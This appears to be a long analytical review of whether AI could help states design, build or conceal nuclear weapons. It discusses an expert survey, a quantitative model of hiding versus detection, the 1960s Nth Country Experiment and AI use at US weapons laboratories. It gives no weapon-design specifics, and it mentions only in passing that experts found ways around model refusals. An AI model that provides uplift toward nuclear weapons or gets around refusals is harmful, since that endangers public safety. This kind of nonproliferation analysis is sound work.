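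A program that already has a working method may gain little from a new one, and its main difficulty may be getting materials or recruiting people. Even if AI would help, the program must weigh the benefit against the cost of computers, data and specialists, and against the risk of a wrong answer. Experts interviewed by Bajema and Zarka often complained that analysts expect too much originality from people who want such weapons. These experts thought most terrorist groups and many states stick with methods they know.

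This argument works well for custom models trained on secret data, which require a large investment and a decision by the program's leaders, but less well for general-purpose assistants. An engineer can use an AI agent to write simulation code without making the program depend on a new technology, and can go back to the old way the next day if the code is bad.

On intent, Bajema and Zarka point out that governments decide whether to build a weapon on the basis of political will, strategy and tolerance for risk, as well as capability. They criticize the literature on AI and biological weapons for ignoring intent, an omission they think has exaggerated that danger and drawn attention away from nuclear and chemical weapons. However, their main interview finding on intent, that AI does not fundamentally change most actors' calculations, is about biological weapons, and they report no equivalent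 finding for nuclear weapons. Intent affects how many states will try to build a bomb, but it has little bearing on how much AI would help a government that has already decided to build one.

Bajema and Zarka stress the gap between digital and physical work as a remaining barrier. A promising simulation can fail in an experiment, and a good design is no use to a state that cannot manufacture it. Teams may even need new tacit knowledge as they learn to work with AI. Many interviewees observed that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

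That is a good rule of thumb for a terrorist group or a country with no nuclear industry, but it is less reliable for a program that is strong in most fields and weak in one. For example, experienced metallurgists might need elementary help with software and would be able to use it.

### Which states would gain the most

Bajema and Zarka are not entirely consistent about which states would benefit most from AI. In the main text, they say that states with strong technical expertise and resources stand to gain the most. In the appendix, they see "limited use" for AI in advanced nuclear states and suggest that it may affect newcomers more. Yet they doubt its value to states without classified data, a group that would include most newcomers.

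Differences in scope explain some of the inconsistency between the statements. The claim about well-resourced states covers all three kinds of weapon, and a state can be rich and technically advanced without having nuclear weapons. The claim about advanced nuclear states covers only design, so AI could still help them with manufacturing, maintenance and delivery.

Even for design, "limited use" may understate AI's value. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a nominee's written answers to a congressional committee about the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. The nominee, Beck, wrote that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernize every warhead in the stockpile, including to optimize designs, and that new applications could give the United States "a continued advantage" in designing and making nuclear weapons. Nominees have reasons to sound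 enthusiastic, and Beck gave no measure of the benefit. Still, a state that is replacing old parts and materials has new engineering problems to solve, even if it settled the basic design decades ago.

The rest of the inconsistency makes sense if a state gains a lot from AI only when it has both important unsolved problems and the people, data and industry to use the solutions. The established nuclear powers have the people, data and industry, but they have already solved most of the basic problems. A country starting from nothing has plenty of unsolved problems but little ability to use the solutions. Countries in between, including threshold states and perhaps nuclear-armed states with small arsenals and few past tests, have some of both.

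Bajema and Zarka's findings suggest that AI would help moderately capable states most, though they do not draw that conclusion for nuclear weapons. They say something similar about biological and chemical weapons, where they expect the greatest advantage to go to "mid-level actors", such as scientists who know the field but not how to turn a material into a weapon. The comparison is loose because nuclear work depends far more on large industrial plants.

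There are also reasons to doubt the inference. A threshold state usually has no access to classified design data, so by Bajema and Zarka's reasoning it would gain more in production and engineering than in weapon design. That could change if it stole the data, and they warn that AI-assisted hacking could expose design information as nuclear-armed states digitize more of it. They also never define the "developing states" they expect AI to help, which could mean a country with a large enrichment program or one with a single research reactor. Finally, even if a state gained more from AI than any other, its gain could still be small.

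If the inference is right, the claim that AI is "not an equaliser" is only partly true. AI would widen the gap between countries with no nuclear industry and threshold states, which have the least work left to do to build a bomb. But it could also narrow the gap between threshold states and the established nuclear powers.

### How much the survey can support

The published study does not show how widely the respondents agreed. The survey produced more than 200 pages of results, but the public version gives no percentages or other breakdown of the answers, only phrases such as "most respondents agreed". On a question with 20 answers, "most" could mean only 11 people. The public version also does not separate the answers of technical experts from those of policy specialists, or say how many respondents had worked on nuclear weapons, so readers cannot tell whether people with design experience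 disagreed with the others.

Most of the published nuclear findings are about whether AI could help with a task, which is easy to agree with because almost any good software could help a little. It would be more useful to know how much AI would add to what a program could do with conventional tools, but the study describes this only with adjectives such as "modest" and "incremental".

Most respondents came from the United States and its allies, which could bias the results, though it is hard to say by how much. American and British weapons scientists work in large laboratories with decades of test data. If they judge AI by what it would add there, they might underrate its value to a program that is under sanctions and short of specialists. But those who have seen how much these laboratories depend on experience might equally be right to doubt that a newcomer could use AI well.

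Agreement among experts also does not measure AI's actual effect, since people who read the same speculative literature and attend the same workshops can all be wrong in the same way. Some respondents may have known about classified work, which would make their judgments better informed than the public literature, but the study does not report this.

The answers have aged too. Bajema and Zarka dated the study September 2025, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation posted it in January 2026, but the experts gave their views over the year before it was finished. Bajema and Zarka described AI agents as a technology that developers were still trying to put to work. Agents now handle long software projects, so the experts' modest view of generative AI is probably out of date for writing and running simulations.

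### Whether the view has changed since 2023

In November 2023, the State Department released a report on AI, arms control and nonproliferation by its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts. The board warned that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). The nuclear findings that Nextgov reported were about detection. The board thought AI could pick up subtle signs that a foreign program was gaining new abilities or that a civilian program was turning military, and it recommended that the State Department work with intelligence agencies to use AI for early detection.

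Nextgov reported no matching warning that AI would help states build nuclear weapons. This does not necessarily mean the board dismissed the possibility, because the State Department had asked for the study in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people in the field were worried about AI and bomb-making. In *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, a primer for diplomats, Bajema (2024) recalled that many specialists used to think a digital technology would hardly affect the physical work of a weapons program, particularly a nuclear one. Bajema considered this a mistake, because weapons programs have used computers and early forms of AI since the 1950s.

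Bajema also thought that opinion had since swung too far the other way. The primer called early assessments of generative AI's help with weapons "overblown" for three reasons. Companies had trained most models to refuse harmful requests, although some experts had shown ways around the refusals. Models also made things up, so a malicious user would need an expert to check the answers. And information alone did not provide tacit knowledge. Bajema expected these barriers to weaken as models improved, and noted that models were already making things up less often.

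Refusals and made-up answers are smaller obstacles for governments, which can use open-weight models and their own experts, so only the point about tacit knowledge applies strongly to states. The primer mostly discussed "malicious actors" in general, so it did not need to address this difference. It forecast that predictive AI would have the most immediate effects, in research and development, production and delivery, the stages of weapons work that involve the most data and automation.

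The 2025 study kept most of the primer's argument, including the importance of data, the distinction between predictive and generative AI, and the doubts about tacit knowledge. Its main change was to distinguish capable states from everyone else and say that capable states would benefit most. Across the three reports, the emphasis widened from AI mainly as a way to detect nuclear programs to AI that could also help them. This shift is not strong evidence that expert opinion as a whole has moved, because Bajema wrote one of the two later reports and co-wrote the other, and the three reports addressed different questions.

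New test results did not drive the change either. In December 2024, Bajema wrote that there were no reliable benchmarks for how much AI models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and called for researchers to create them. In their study nine months later, Bajema and Zarka recommended establishing a baseline and frequently testing a wide range of models against it.

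## The view that AI could wear down the barriers to the bomb

David Allison of Yale and Stephen Herzog of the James Martin Center made the most developed case that AI could weaken the barriers to nuclear weapons, in an article published in *Risk Analysis* in September 2025. They ask whether AI could let a state develop nuclear weapons without other countries finding out, whereas Bajema and Zarka, in their study published the same month, asked how much AI could help with each stage of the work.

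Some earlier claims were bolder. In *The fast and the deadly* (2024), a European Leadership Network article for a German Foreign Office conference, Oliver Meier wrote that people who now lack the knowledge to produce fissile material can acquire nuclear weapons with AI's help. Allison and Herzog cite Meier but think that those trying to detect weapons programs probably have the advantage today and could lose it within years.

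### Why AI might help a state hide

Allison and Herzog accept that hardly anyone would pay for an AI system that only does weapons-related engineering. But companies have commercial reasons to make general-purpose models good at all of science, so a model built to automate spreadsheets or discover drugs ends up with some skills a weapons program could use.

This argument explains well why models keep getting better at science, but it is less convincing about how much of that ability carries over to nuclear weapons, because commercial firms lack the most useful data, which are secret. Allison and Herzog write that models as early as GPT-4 showed potential to help with weapons of mass destruction, but one of the three works they cite for this is about biological weapons and another is about chemical attacks.

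They then argue that models may replace scarce expertise. In the worst case, they write, the best systems could rival a whole team of weapon designers within a few years, especially by passing on tacit knowledge. Nobody has publicly shown a model passing on such knowledge for nuclear work. Replacing experts could also help keep a program secret, because foreign intelligence agencies would have fewer specialists to watch.

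Weaponization is already hard to detect because a state can do it in small laboratories, so monitors mostly watch for the production of fissile material. AI would make much difference to secrecy only if it helped a state produce that material less conspicuously. Allison and Herzog think it could do so in combination with 3D printing and other advanced manufacturing, which might let a state make parts it now has to buy abroad under export controls.

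They also expect governments to change what they attempt if the odds of discovery change. They borrow three strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A hedging state builds up its abilities under the legal cover of a civilian program and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A hiding state works in secret and hopes to present the world with a finished arsenal. A sprinting state tries to build the bomb as fast as it can, more or less openly. If detection weakens, a hedging state might start to hide. If detection suddenly improves, a hiding state might give up, or it might sprint because it expects to be found out anyway.

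### Why detection might fall behind

Allison and Herzog expect detection to keep improving in jumps after crises, as it did after Iraq and Khan. An older example is the CORONA spy satellites, which the United States built out of Cold War anxiety. Even when a better tool exists, inspectors may wait years to use it because of concerns about sovereignty and commercial secrecy, slow testing, or bureaucracy. A few governments pay for most of the work on detection, while the market pays for the AI that a proliferator might use. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), written by the organizers of the Asilomar conference, similarly argues that commercial models are developing much faster than the institutions meant to prevent nuclear war.

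The contrast is probably overstated. Allison and Herzog describe commercial satellites that photograph the Earth every day, heat sensors that could reveal reactors and enrichment plants, and software that picks out suspicious trade. Private companies also drive much of this work, and a model that is good at everything should also be good at reading satellite images. The argument is stronger on how quickly inspectors can start using such tools, because an international agency needs its member states' consent for new methods and a secret program does not.

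### The Relative Advantage Index

To see how this race might turn out, Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model around what they call the Relative Advantage Index (RAI). It is a subtraction:

RAI = hiding capability − detection capability

The scores for hiding and detection have no natural unit. For 2025, the starting year, Allison and Herzog set hiding at 20 and detection at 50, which gives an index of −30. They chose these numbers to reflect a consensus that detection is well ahead of hiding.

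Hiding capability follows an S-shaped curve, which climbs quickly at first and then levels off:

hiding capability = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years since 2025 and g is the growth rate, which differs between scenarios. Allison and Herzog cap the score at 120 because even perfect design advice would not free a program from physical limits, such as how much material it can process. Detection capability rises in two steps, from 50 to 55 in year 3 and then to 59 in year 7. They compare these steps to past improvements such as environmental swipe sampling and routine high-resolution satellite imagery.

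The index then determines the chance that other countries detect a covert attempt:

detection probability = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

This probability is close to 1 when detectors are far ahead and falls to 0.1 when hiders are far ahead. It goes no lower because Allison and Herzog assume that there is always some chance of discovery. The formula's result drops abruptly between these extremes, from about 98 percent when detectors are 10 points ahead to about 12 percent when hiders are 10 points ahead.

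Equation 2 in the article, a simpler version of this formula without the 10 percent floor, has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make detection more likely the further ahead the hiders were. That sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the version above, equation 5, matches the article's explanation and reproduces its results.

The last input is the rate of covert attempts, which Allison and Herzog assume is 0.05 a year worldwide, or one every twenty years. They count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to make fissile material but have not built weapons, and give each a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret program. As a check, they list four secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of about 0.06 a year. This is close to their assumption,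 but the list includes only discovered programs, so the actual number of attempts is unknown.

Allison and Herzog multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of missing one, then add up the result over ten years to get the expected number of undetected attempts. An expected number of 0.40, for example, corresponds to a 33 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt.

### The results, and how to get them by hand

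Allison and Herzog ran the model with three growth rates. In the Limited AI scenario, models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and the ability to hide a weapons program doubles every three years at first. In the Disruptive AI scenario, commercial progress is steady and the doubling time is 25 months. In the Transformative AI scenario, AI helps to improve AI and the doubling time is seven months. They also ran two variants of each scenario, one with a "moonshot" of early, large investments in detection and one in which more states attempt a bomb once hiding becomes easy.

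| | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate g, per year | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.19 |
| Year in which hiding takes the lead | 6.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Expected undetected attempts in ten years | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| With the detection moonshot | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| If states respond to opportunity | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| With both | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

A short calculation comes close to the main results because detection probability changes so abruptly. In the model, detectors catch nearly every attempt while they lead. Once hiders lead, detectors soon catch only one in ten, which leaves about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts a year worldwide. The expected total of undetected attempts is therefore roughly 0.045 times the number of years hiders lead.

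In the Limited AI scenario, hiding capability matches the detection score, then 55, after about 6.3 years. It stays higher for the remaining 3.7 years, which gives 0.045 × 3.7, or 0.17. In the Disruptive AI scenario, hiding capability is higher from about year 4.4, or for 5.6 years, and the same calculation gives 0.25, just under the published 0.26. In the Transformative AI scenario, it is higher from about year 1.1, or for 8.9 years, which gives 0.40.

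These three figures depend almost entirely on the date when hiding overtakes detection, the rate of attempts and the 10 percent floor. Changing the hiders' eventual lead from 20 points to 60 barely changes them.

The moonshot raises the detection score by 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6, and makes detection probability respond more sharply to the index. This delays when hiders take the lead. In the Disruptive AI scenario, the delay is nearly three years, from about year 4.4 to year 7.2, which halves the expected number of undetected attempts. In the Transformative AI scenario, hiding grows so fast that the delay is only about four months, and the expected number of undetected attempts hardly changes.

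The most encouraging figure, 0.00 for the moonshot in the Limited AI scenario, partly reflects where the calculation stops. Allison and Herzog treat the date when hiding overtakes detection as infinitely far away in this case. But by their own formula, hiding capability is about 80 in year 10 and would pass the detection score of 82 about four months later, because detection stops improving after year 6. The moonshot would give governments several years to make further improvements, but not a permanent lead.

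### When more states try

The first version of the model keeps the rate of attempts at 0.05 a year, however easy hiding becomes. Allison and Herzog doubt that this is realistic, since states that avoided secret programs for fear of discovery might reconsider. In a second version, the rate rises as the hiders' lead grows, up to a maximum of 0.20 a year. The increase is small at first and becomes large as the lead approaches and passes 40 points. They picture two or three previously deterred states starting secret programs, perhaps partly because they fear that rivals are doing the same.

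This makes no difference in the Limited AI scenario, where hiders never get far enough ahead. It raises the figure from 0.26 to 0.36 in the Disruptive AI scenario and from 0.40 to 1.44 in the Transformative AI scenario. A figure of 1.44 means a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade.

A hand calculation again comes close if the rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.20 when the lead reaches 40 points, which happens after about 2.3 years in the Transformative AI scenario. Hiders are ahead for 1.2 years at the old rate and 7.7 years at the new one, so the total is 0.045 × 1.2 + 0.18 × 7.7 = 1.44. The article's printed formula, which raises the rate gradually, gives about 1.3.

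Nearly all of the most alarming number therefore comes from assuming that the rate of attempts quadruples. This assumption is about politics, and Allison and Herzog say they chose the relevant values for plausibility because there is no precedent to measure. The assumption is somewhat reasonable, but making a weapons program easier to hide would not change the political reasons that have kept many capable states from trying to build a bomb.

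Allison and Herzog conclude that if methods of hiding nuclear programs improve at a moderate pace, early investment in detection can contain most of the risk, and acting two years sooner can help more than doubling the improvement in detection. If hiding improves as fast as in the Transformative AI scenario, they think governments would get more from controls on the technology itself, such as limits on the release of powerful models, and from reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons.

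Two principles from the Asilomar conference take a similar approach. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) want governments to pair restrictions on dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce the incentives to acquire them. They also want to protect the AI models that monitors use from becoming tools for evading detection. A state that obtained the monitors' software, or built something similar, could test its own concealment against it. The 2025 model leaves out this danger because it treats hiding and detection as separate lines of progress.

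### What the numbers depend on

The results follow from the growth rates that Allison and Herzog assumed, so they are not evidence that AI provides uplift. Even without a model, it is clear that hiders will eventually take the lead if hiding capability grows faster than detection. The model is useful for comparing policies if the assumptions hold. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic framework and not a predictive tool. *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), an online simulator where readers can change the assumptions, describes the model as "a conceptual framework, not a forecast".

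The growth rates come from measures that have little to do with hiding a weapons program. For Limited AI, Allison and Herzog use the spread of 3D printing and of commercial satellite imagery, although satellite imagery mostly helps those trying to detect a program. For Disruptive AI, they use the two-year doubling of transistors on a chip and the 25 months between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. Even if o3 was in some sense twice as good as GPT-4, a state would not necessarily be able to hide a program twice as well.

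Hiding capability also combines abilities that may not improve together. Allison and Herzog define it as the ability to evade detection, but they count design software, simulation and other tools that help a state build the weapon. Faster design work would not make an enrichment plant any harder to find, so a state could finish a design and still have a plant that is easy to detect. If AI mostly helps with design and calculation, the index overstates how much AI helps with secrecy.

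The results also depend on the starting scores. Allison and Herzog report that their results are stable if the initial gap between hiding and detection changes by up to 20 percent, but this is roughly true of the fastest scenario and not of the slowest. If hiding started at 14 instead of 20, widening the gap by 20 percent to 36 points, hiders in the Limited AI scenario would take the lead only in about year 8.7, and the expected number of undetected attempts would fall from 0.17 to about 0.06. The scale has no unit, so nobody can say whether 14 or 20 is the better number.

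The model's detection probability for the present is also higher than the standard it was meant to match. Allison and Herzog set the steepness of the detection formula to match a standard that inspectors use, a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of material. But with detectors 30 points ahead, as in 2025, the formula gives a probability above 99.99 percent. It gives 90 percent only when their lead has shrunk to about 5 points. The model therefore starts by assuming that secret programs almost never stay hidden, which is hard to reconcile with how long Iraq's went unnoticed.

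In the model, the outcome of each attempt also depends only on the balance between hiding and detection when it begins. Real programs run for years, which gives other governments many chances to notice a purchase, a defector or a building. A state that started in year 7 might be well hidden then but exposed in year 9. This simplification makes the later years look worse than they probably would be.

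Governments in the model also do not react to events. Detection upgrades arrive on fixed dates, even if hiders are 60 points ahead and several states have started secret programs. This conflicts with Allison and Herzog's own history, in which crises lead governments to improve detection. The model therefore does not account for Montgomery's objection that countermeasures and the difficulty of adoption keep the net effect of new technology small. In Allison and Herzog's defense, governments may react too late.

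Allison and Herzog tested how much the results change with six of the assumptions. The size of the response to opportunity mattered most. Letting the rate of attempts rise sixfold instead of twofold more than doubled the expected number of undetected attempts. They report this for all three growth rates, but it cannot be right for Limited AI, because they also found that opportunity made no difference in that case. Lowering the detection floor from 25 percent to 5 percent raised the risk by about a quarter. Changing the ceiling on hiding, or the lead at which more states start to try, shifted the risk by around 40 percent across the full range they tested. The steepness of the detection formula had hardly any effect.

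Allison and Herzog report a check in which raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but this appears to be wrong. By their formula, the risk should fall by only about 6 percent, because the share of attempts that detectors miss would fall from 90 to 85 percent. This weakens their recommendation to raise the floor, for example through wider environmental sampling. A higher floor would still help, but once hiding had outpaced detection, only a very large increase would reduce the risk much.

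These problems do not undermine the basic point that slow institutions could fail to keep up with fast technology, but they do mean that the decimals in the table should carry little weight. The order of the scenarios is more reliable than any single figure, as is the finding that early improvements in detection help most when concealment improves at a moderate pace.

### What has changed since 2025

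Models have advanced beyond the ability of a capable graduate student, as their results in mathematics show, so the Limited AI scenario's premise that they would level off there is already out of date. Allison and Herzog were right to doubt the view that language models could never produce new scientific knowledge.

The world could still end up with the slowest result, 0.17, rather than 0.40 or 1.44, even if AI is far more capable than the Limited AI scenario allowed. The growth rate in that scenario describes how fast states get better at hiding, and it came mostly from the spread of older technologies. Hiding capability could still double only every three years if the difficult part of hiding a program is concealing buildings, purchases and people.

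Allison and Herzog give no source for the seven-month doubling time in the Transformative AI scenario, but it matches an estimate published in 2025 by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the estimates come from agents' performance on more than a hundred software tasks, so they don't measure how well anyone can hide a centrifuge plant.

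Progress on those tasks has since sped up. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* described an early 2026 update that found a faster trend from 2024 on, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gave METR's doubling time as about 129 days as of October 2026. Using this faster rate in Allison and Herzog's formula would move the point when hiders take the lead from year 1.1 to about year 0.6. The expected number of undetected attempts would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42, because the model assumes 0.045 attempts a year, which limits the total to 0.45 in a decade unless more states start to try.

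Faster AI on its own barely changes the model's worst case. Two other factors matter much more, and neither can be inferred from progress on software tasks. They are how much AI's skill improves concealment and whether governments that could build a bomb would choose to. The second mostly concerns states that already have a lot of nuclear technology. Herzog says the research is about where AI could shift incentives among "highly latent nuclear states", and the assumed rate of attempts comes from about ten such countries. On this point Allison and Herzog are closer to the skeptics than their conclusions suggest. Stewart denies that AI would give a bomb to a state that could not otherwise build one, but most of the states in Allison and Herzog's calculation could build one without AI.

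## Whether weapon design and simulation hold states back

Designing a nuclear weapon is mostly physics, calculation and software, all of which AI already does well, so design is the part of a program where help from AI is easiest to imagine. How much AI would help depends on the kind of weapon the state wants. American scientists solved the basic problem in 1945, so a government that would settle for a similar weapon has little left to discover. Calculation matters much more for a warhead small enough for a missile, or for an advanced design that the government can trust without a test explosion.

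### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public information. The project is the nearest thing to a test of whether a weapon can be designed from open sources. Analysts at the time worried about the "Nth country", their term for whichever state got the bomb next. Government reviewers have blacked out most of the project's reports, but the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, used the released parts to describe how the project worked.

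Livermore chose two new PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory in 1966. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, such that building a few would noticeably affect a small country's foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified and get unclassified technical help, including calculations on the laboratory's computers. They held security clearances because the law treated any weapon design they produced as secret from the start, but they had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give away an answer.

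Livermore had expected the work to take a year. The team finished its final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort, and the design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, an experienced weapon designer there, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to the Hiroshima bomb.

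Nobody built the weapon, so this verdict depends on the judgment of Livermore's designers. They had designed real weapons and seen them tested, but the government still withholds their detailed conclusions. The three years may overstate how long a simple weapon would take. The team chose the harder of the two types that the United States had used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers, F.S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

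The experiment left out nearly everything that makes a weapons program expensive. The team assumed that its imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. One appendix lists plutonium production as the major expense, with an estimated $60 million for the facilities, in the money of the time, and about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The three person-years of design work were a tiny expense by comparison. If an AI system had produced the whole design within hours, the country would have saved little money and would still have had to wait for the plutonium.

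Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, since the participants were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had free access to Livermore's library, and they reported some "possible security leaks" at the laboratory and in published work, which may have helped them. These caveats matter a lot for a terrorist group but less for a government, which can usually find three good physicists and can now search a much larger open literature than existed in 1964.

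Some states have still wanted help with design. Libya obtained weapon-design documents from Khan's network although it was nowhere near producing the material for a weapon, and it handed them over when it gave up its program. This shows that a state with a badly run program may want such help, but it doesn't show that a state with a competent program needs it.

### Smaller, newer and untested weapons

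The same experiment also supports the view that weapon design does hold states back. The team's design would have fit in an airplane or a truck but not on a missile. Dobson and Selden thought it was credible without a test, but they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, are the much more powerful type that the established nuclear powers rely on.

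Testing has become politically damaging, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon in this century. A test would also expose a secret program. South Africa had built six weapons by the end of the 1980s and never openly tested one, which suggests that a government content with a simple weapon can do without tests. A government that wants a better weapon without testing has to rely on simulation, where AI might help.

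The American laboratories have worked under a similar restriction since the United States stopped testing in the early 1990s. They use supercomputers to simulate a nuclear blast and the effects of different materials and conditions, the journalist Joshua Keating explained in the podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026). If AI makes that work much faster, it could in principle do the same for other states.

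### What the weapons laboratories report

Most of the public information, much of it about plans, comes from the three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees them. In November 2025, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a program to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and add AI to them. Scoles (2026), in *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, counted seven challenges about nuclear weapons and national security among the program's first 26, though some are about detecting nuclear threats. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, expects Genesis to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production. Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, also wants the laboratories to devise new types of weapon quickly, beyond the upgrades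 already planned.

The most prominent result so far is Aires Tide, an 11-foot vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a weapon would experience on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced that AI, supercomputers and 3D printing had made the work "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than with traditional manufacturing. The announcement does not include the calculation behind either number. 3Dnatives (2026), a trade publication on 3D printing, reported that the team designed, built and tested the vehicle in five months instead of the usual two years or so, which is closer to five times faster. Aerospace Testing International dated the work from October 2025 to March 2026. The drop tests in Utah followed in May, and including the time up to those tests reduces the speedup to about three times.

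Even a threefold speedup is large, but Aires Tide is a test vehicle, not a warhead, and nobody has published how much of the time saved came from AI and how much from 3D printing or the project's priority. The project was also a showcase. The NNSA called it the first tangible demonstration of Genesis, although by Aerospace Testing International's dates the team started work the month before Genesis existed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* is more cautious and presents faster, cheaper new weapons as a future possibility.

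Livermore has built a working tool that is more relevant to design. *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) describes a system that connects language models to one of the laboratory's own physics programs to design targets for fusion experiments. A researcher describes a change in ordinary language, and the AI agents translate it into valid input, run the simulation and collect the results. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*, researchers used to write and launch each job by hand, which could take days or weeks, and can now explore thousands of variations in parallel. "Days or weeks" describes the old method and isn't a timed comparison with the new one. Running more simulations also doesn't necessarily finish a design sooner, because someone still has to decide which results to believe.

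Los Alamos uses commercial models on classified problems. NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network there, was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a Vox reporter's account of how an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the model's weights in locked metal briefcases. The same account quotes Grider, a Los Alamos staff member, who found demand overwhelming and was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". This is good evidence that scientists find the models useful, but it doesn't show how much time the models save.

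Three Sandia engineers, each with less than five years there, won funding for more mundane AI tools that would catch missing parameters in part definitions, flag sensitive information before the official classification review, and turn documents into engineering models. Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* (2026) gives no figures for time saved, and the work was due to continue for another couple of years. Small corrections like these could save a large organization a lot of time, because a mistake in one part's paperwork can delay everything that depends on that part, but a new program with a few dozen designers would have less paperwork to fix.

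The laboratories have also achieved large time savings that they don't attribute to AI. The NNSA reported in its *ASC Newsletter*, which covers its simulation program, that the time needed to model the complete system for a new warhead, the W93, had dropped from six months to six weeks. It credited a partnership between Sandia's simulation experts and the warhead team. 3Dnatives' figures imply about the same speedup for Aires Tide, so comparing AI-assisted work with how a laboratory worked a few years ago can easily overstate what AI added.

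Some of the most ambitious figures are targets. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog critical of the laboratories, reported after an industry conference in 2026 that officials expect the time needed to design and develop new weapons to fall by a factor of two to three. The group attributes this partly to looser rules on safety, security and construction, and does not mention AI as the cause. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) promises to speed up "all aspects" of weapon design, experiments and production. It is best read as a funding pitch, because it asks for sustained investment and lists the laboratory's government affairs adviser as the contact.

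None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up warhead design, though the laboratories may have secret measurements of this. The public record supports a narrower conclusion, that AI already makes simulations much easier to set up and probably helped produce some non-nuclear hardware faster.

### Why a new program might not see the same gains

The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, so its laboratories have a large amount of data for AI to use. Scoles reports that Genesis will use AI to search the results of classified experiments and weapons tests, and Los Alamos wants to train its own advanced models on its "unique weapons testing data". New weapons programs have no comparable data.

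Test data matter mainly because they show whether a simulation is right. Any simulation simplifies the physics, and its developers have to estimate some quantities they cannot calculate exactly. They validate the program by using it to predict the results of past experiments. If the predictions are good, they can trust the program for designs similar to those tested, but they trust it less as designs become more different. An unvalidated program will still produce detailed and plausible results, and its users may not be able to tell when those results are wrong.

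An AI model trained on the output of a flawed simulation learns the flaws and reproduces them faster. Even weapons laboratories find this problem difficult. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has run a project on machine learning for weapons work since 2019. The project's goals include learning from sparse data and making models that people can validate and explain.

The laboratories also have people who can recognize a bad answer. In a large laboratory, senior designers review the work of junior ones. A newcomer using AI would have fewer such reviewers and many more designs to review. Frank made a related point in the 1960s, when many people still believed that a country could pass on the secret of the bomb on a few sheets of paper. He argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would think understanding much harder to transfer.

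Laboratory officials have published little about whether other countries could get the same benefits. When they mention proliferation in connection with AI, they mostly describe it as something AI could help detect. Williams comes closest to addressing the question when he writes that people can't simply tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon "and expect to get anything useful out of it". He says this is because the laboratories license a commercial model with specially configured safeguards and run it on classified computers cut off from outside networks, so that only the US government sees the results.

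That is a good reason to think that outsiders can't use the American system, but it doesn't rule out another government building its own. According to Williams, the AI behind Aires Tide was a leading commercial model, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading commercial ones. The AI is therefore the easiest part for another country to obtain, while the test data and the validated programs would be much harder to match.

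A lack of data is a much bigger obstacle to designing advanced weapons than simple ones. Dobson and Selden had no secret test data either, and Livermore judged that their design would have worked. Skeptics can therefore argue that states don't need AI to design a simple weapon, and that AI can't supply the data they would need for an advanced one.

This is a strong argument, but it leaves out the weapons between a first bomb and a hydrogen bomb. A state might want only a weapon that is lighter and more reliable than its first. The early nuclear powers made that progress with slow computers and a series of tests, and it is unclear how much of it a country could now make with fast computers and few tests. The question matters most for countries that have some test results of their own, such as North Korea, which has conducted six tests.

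### The reply that models can write the software

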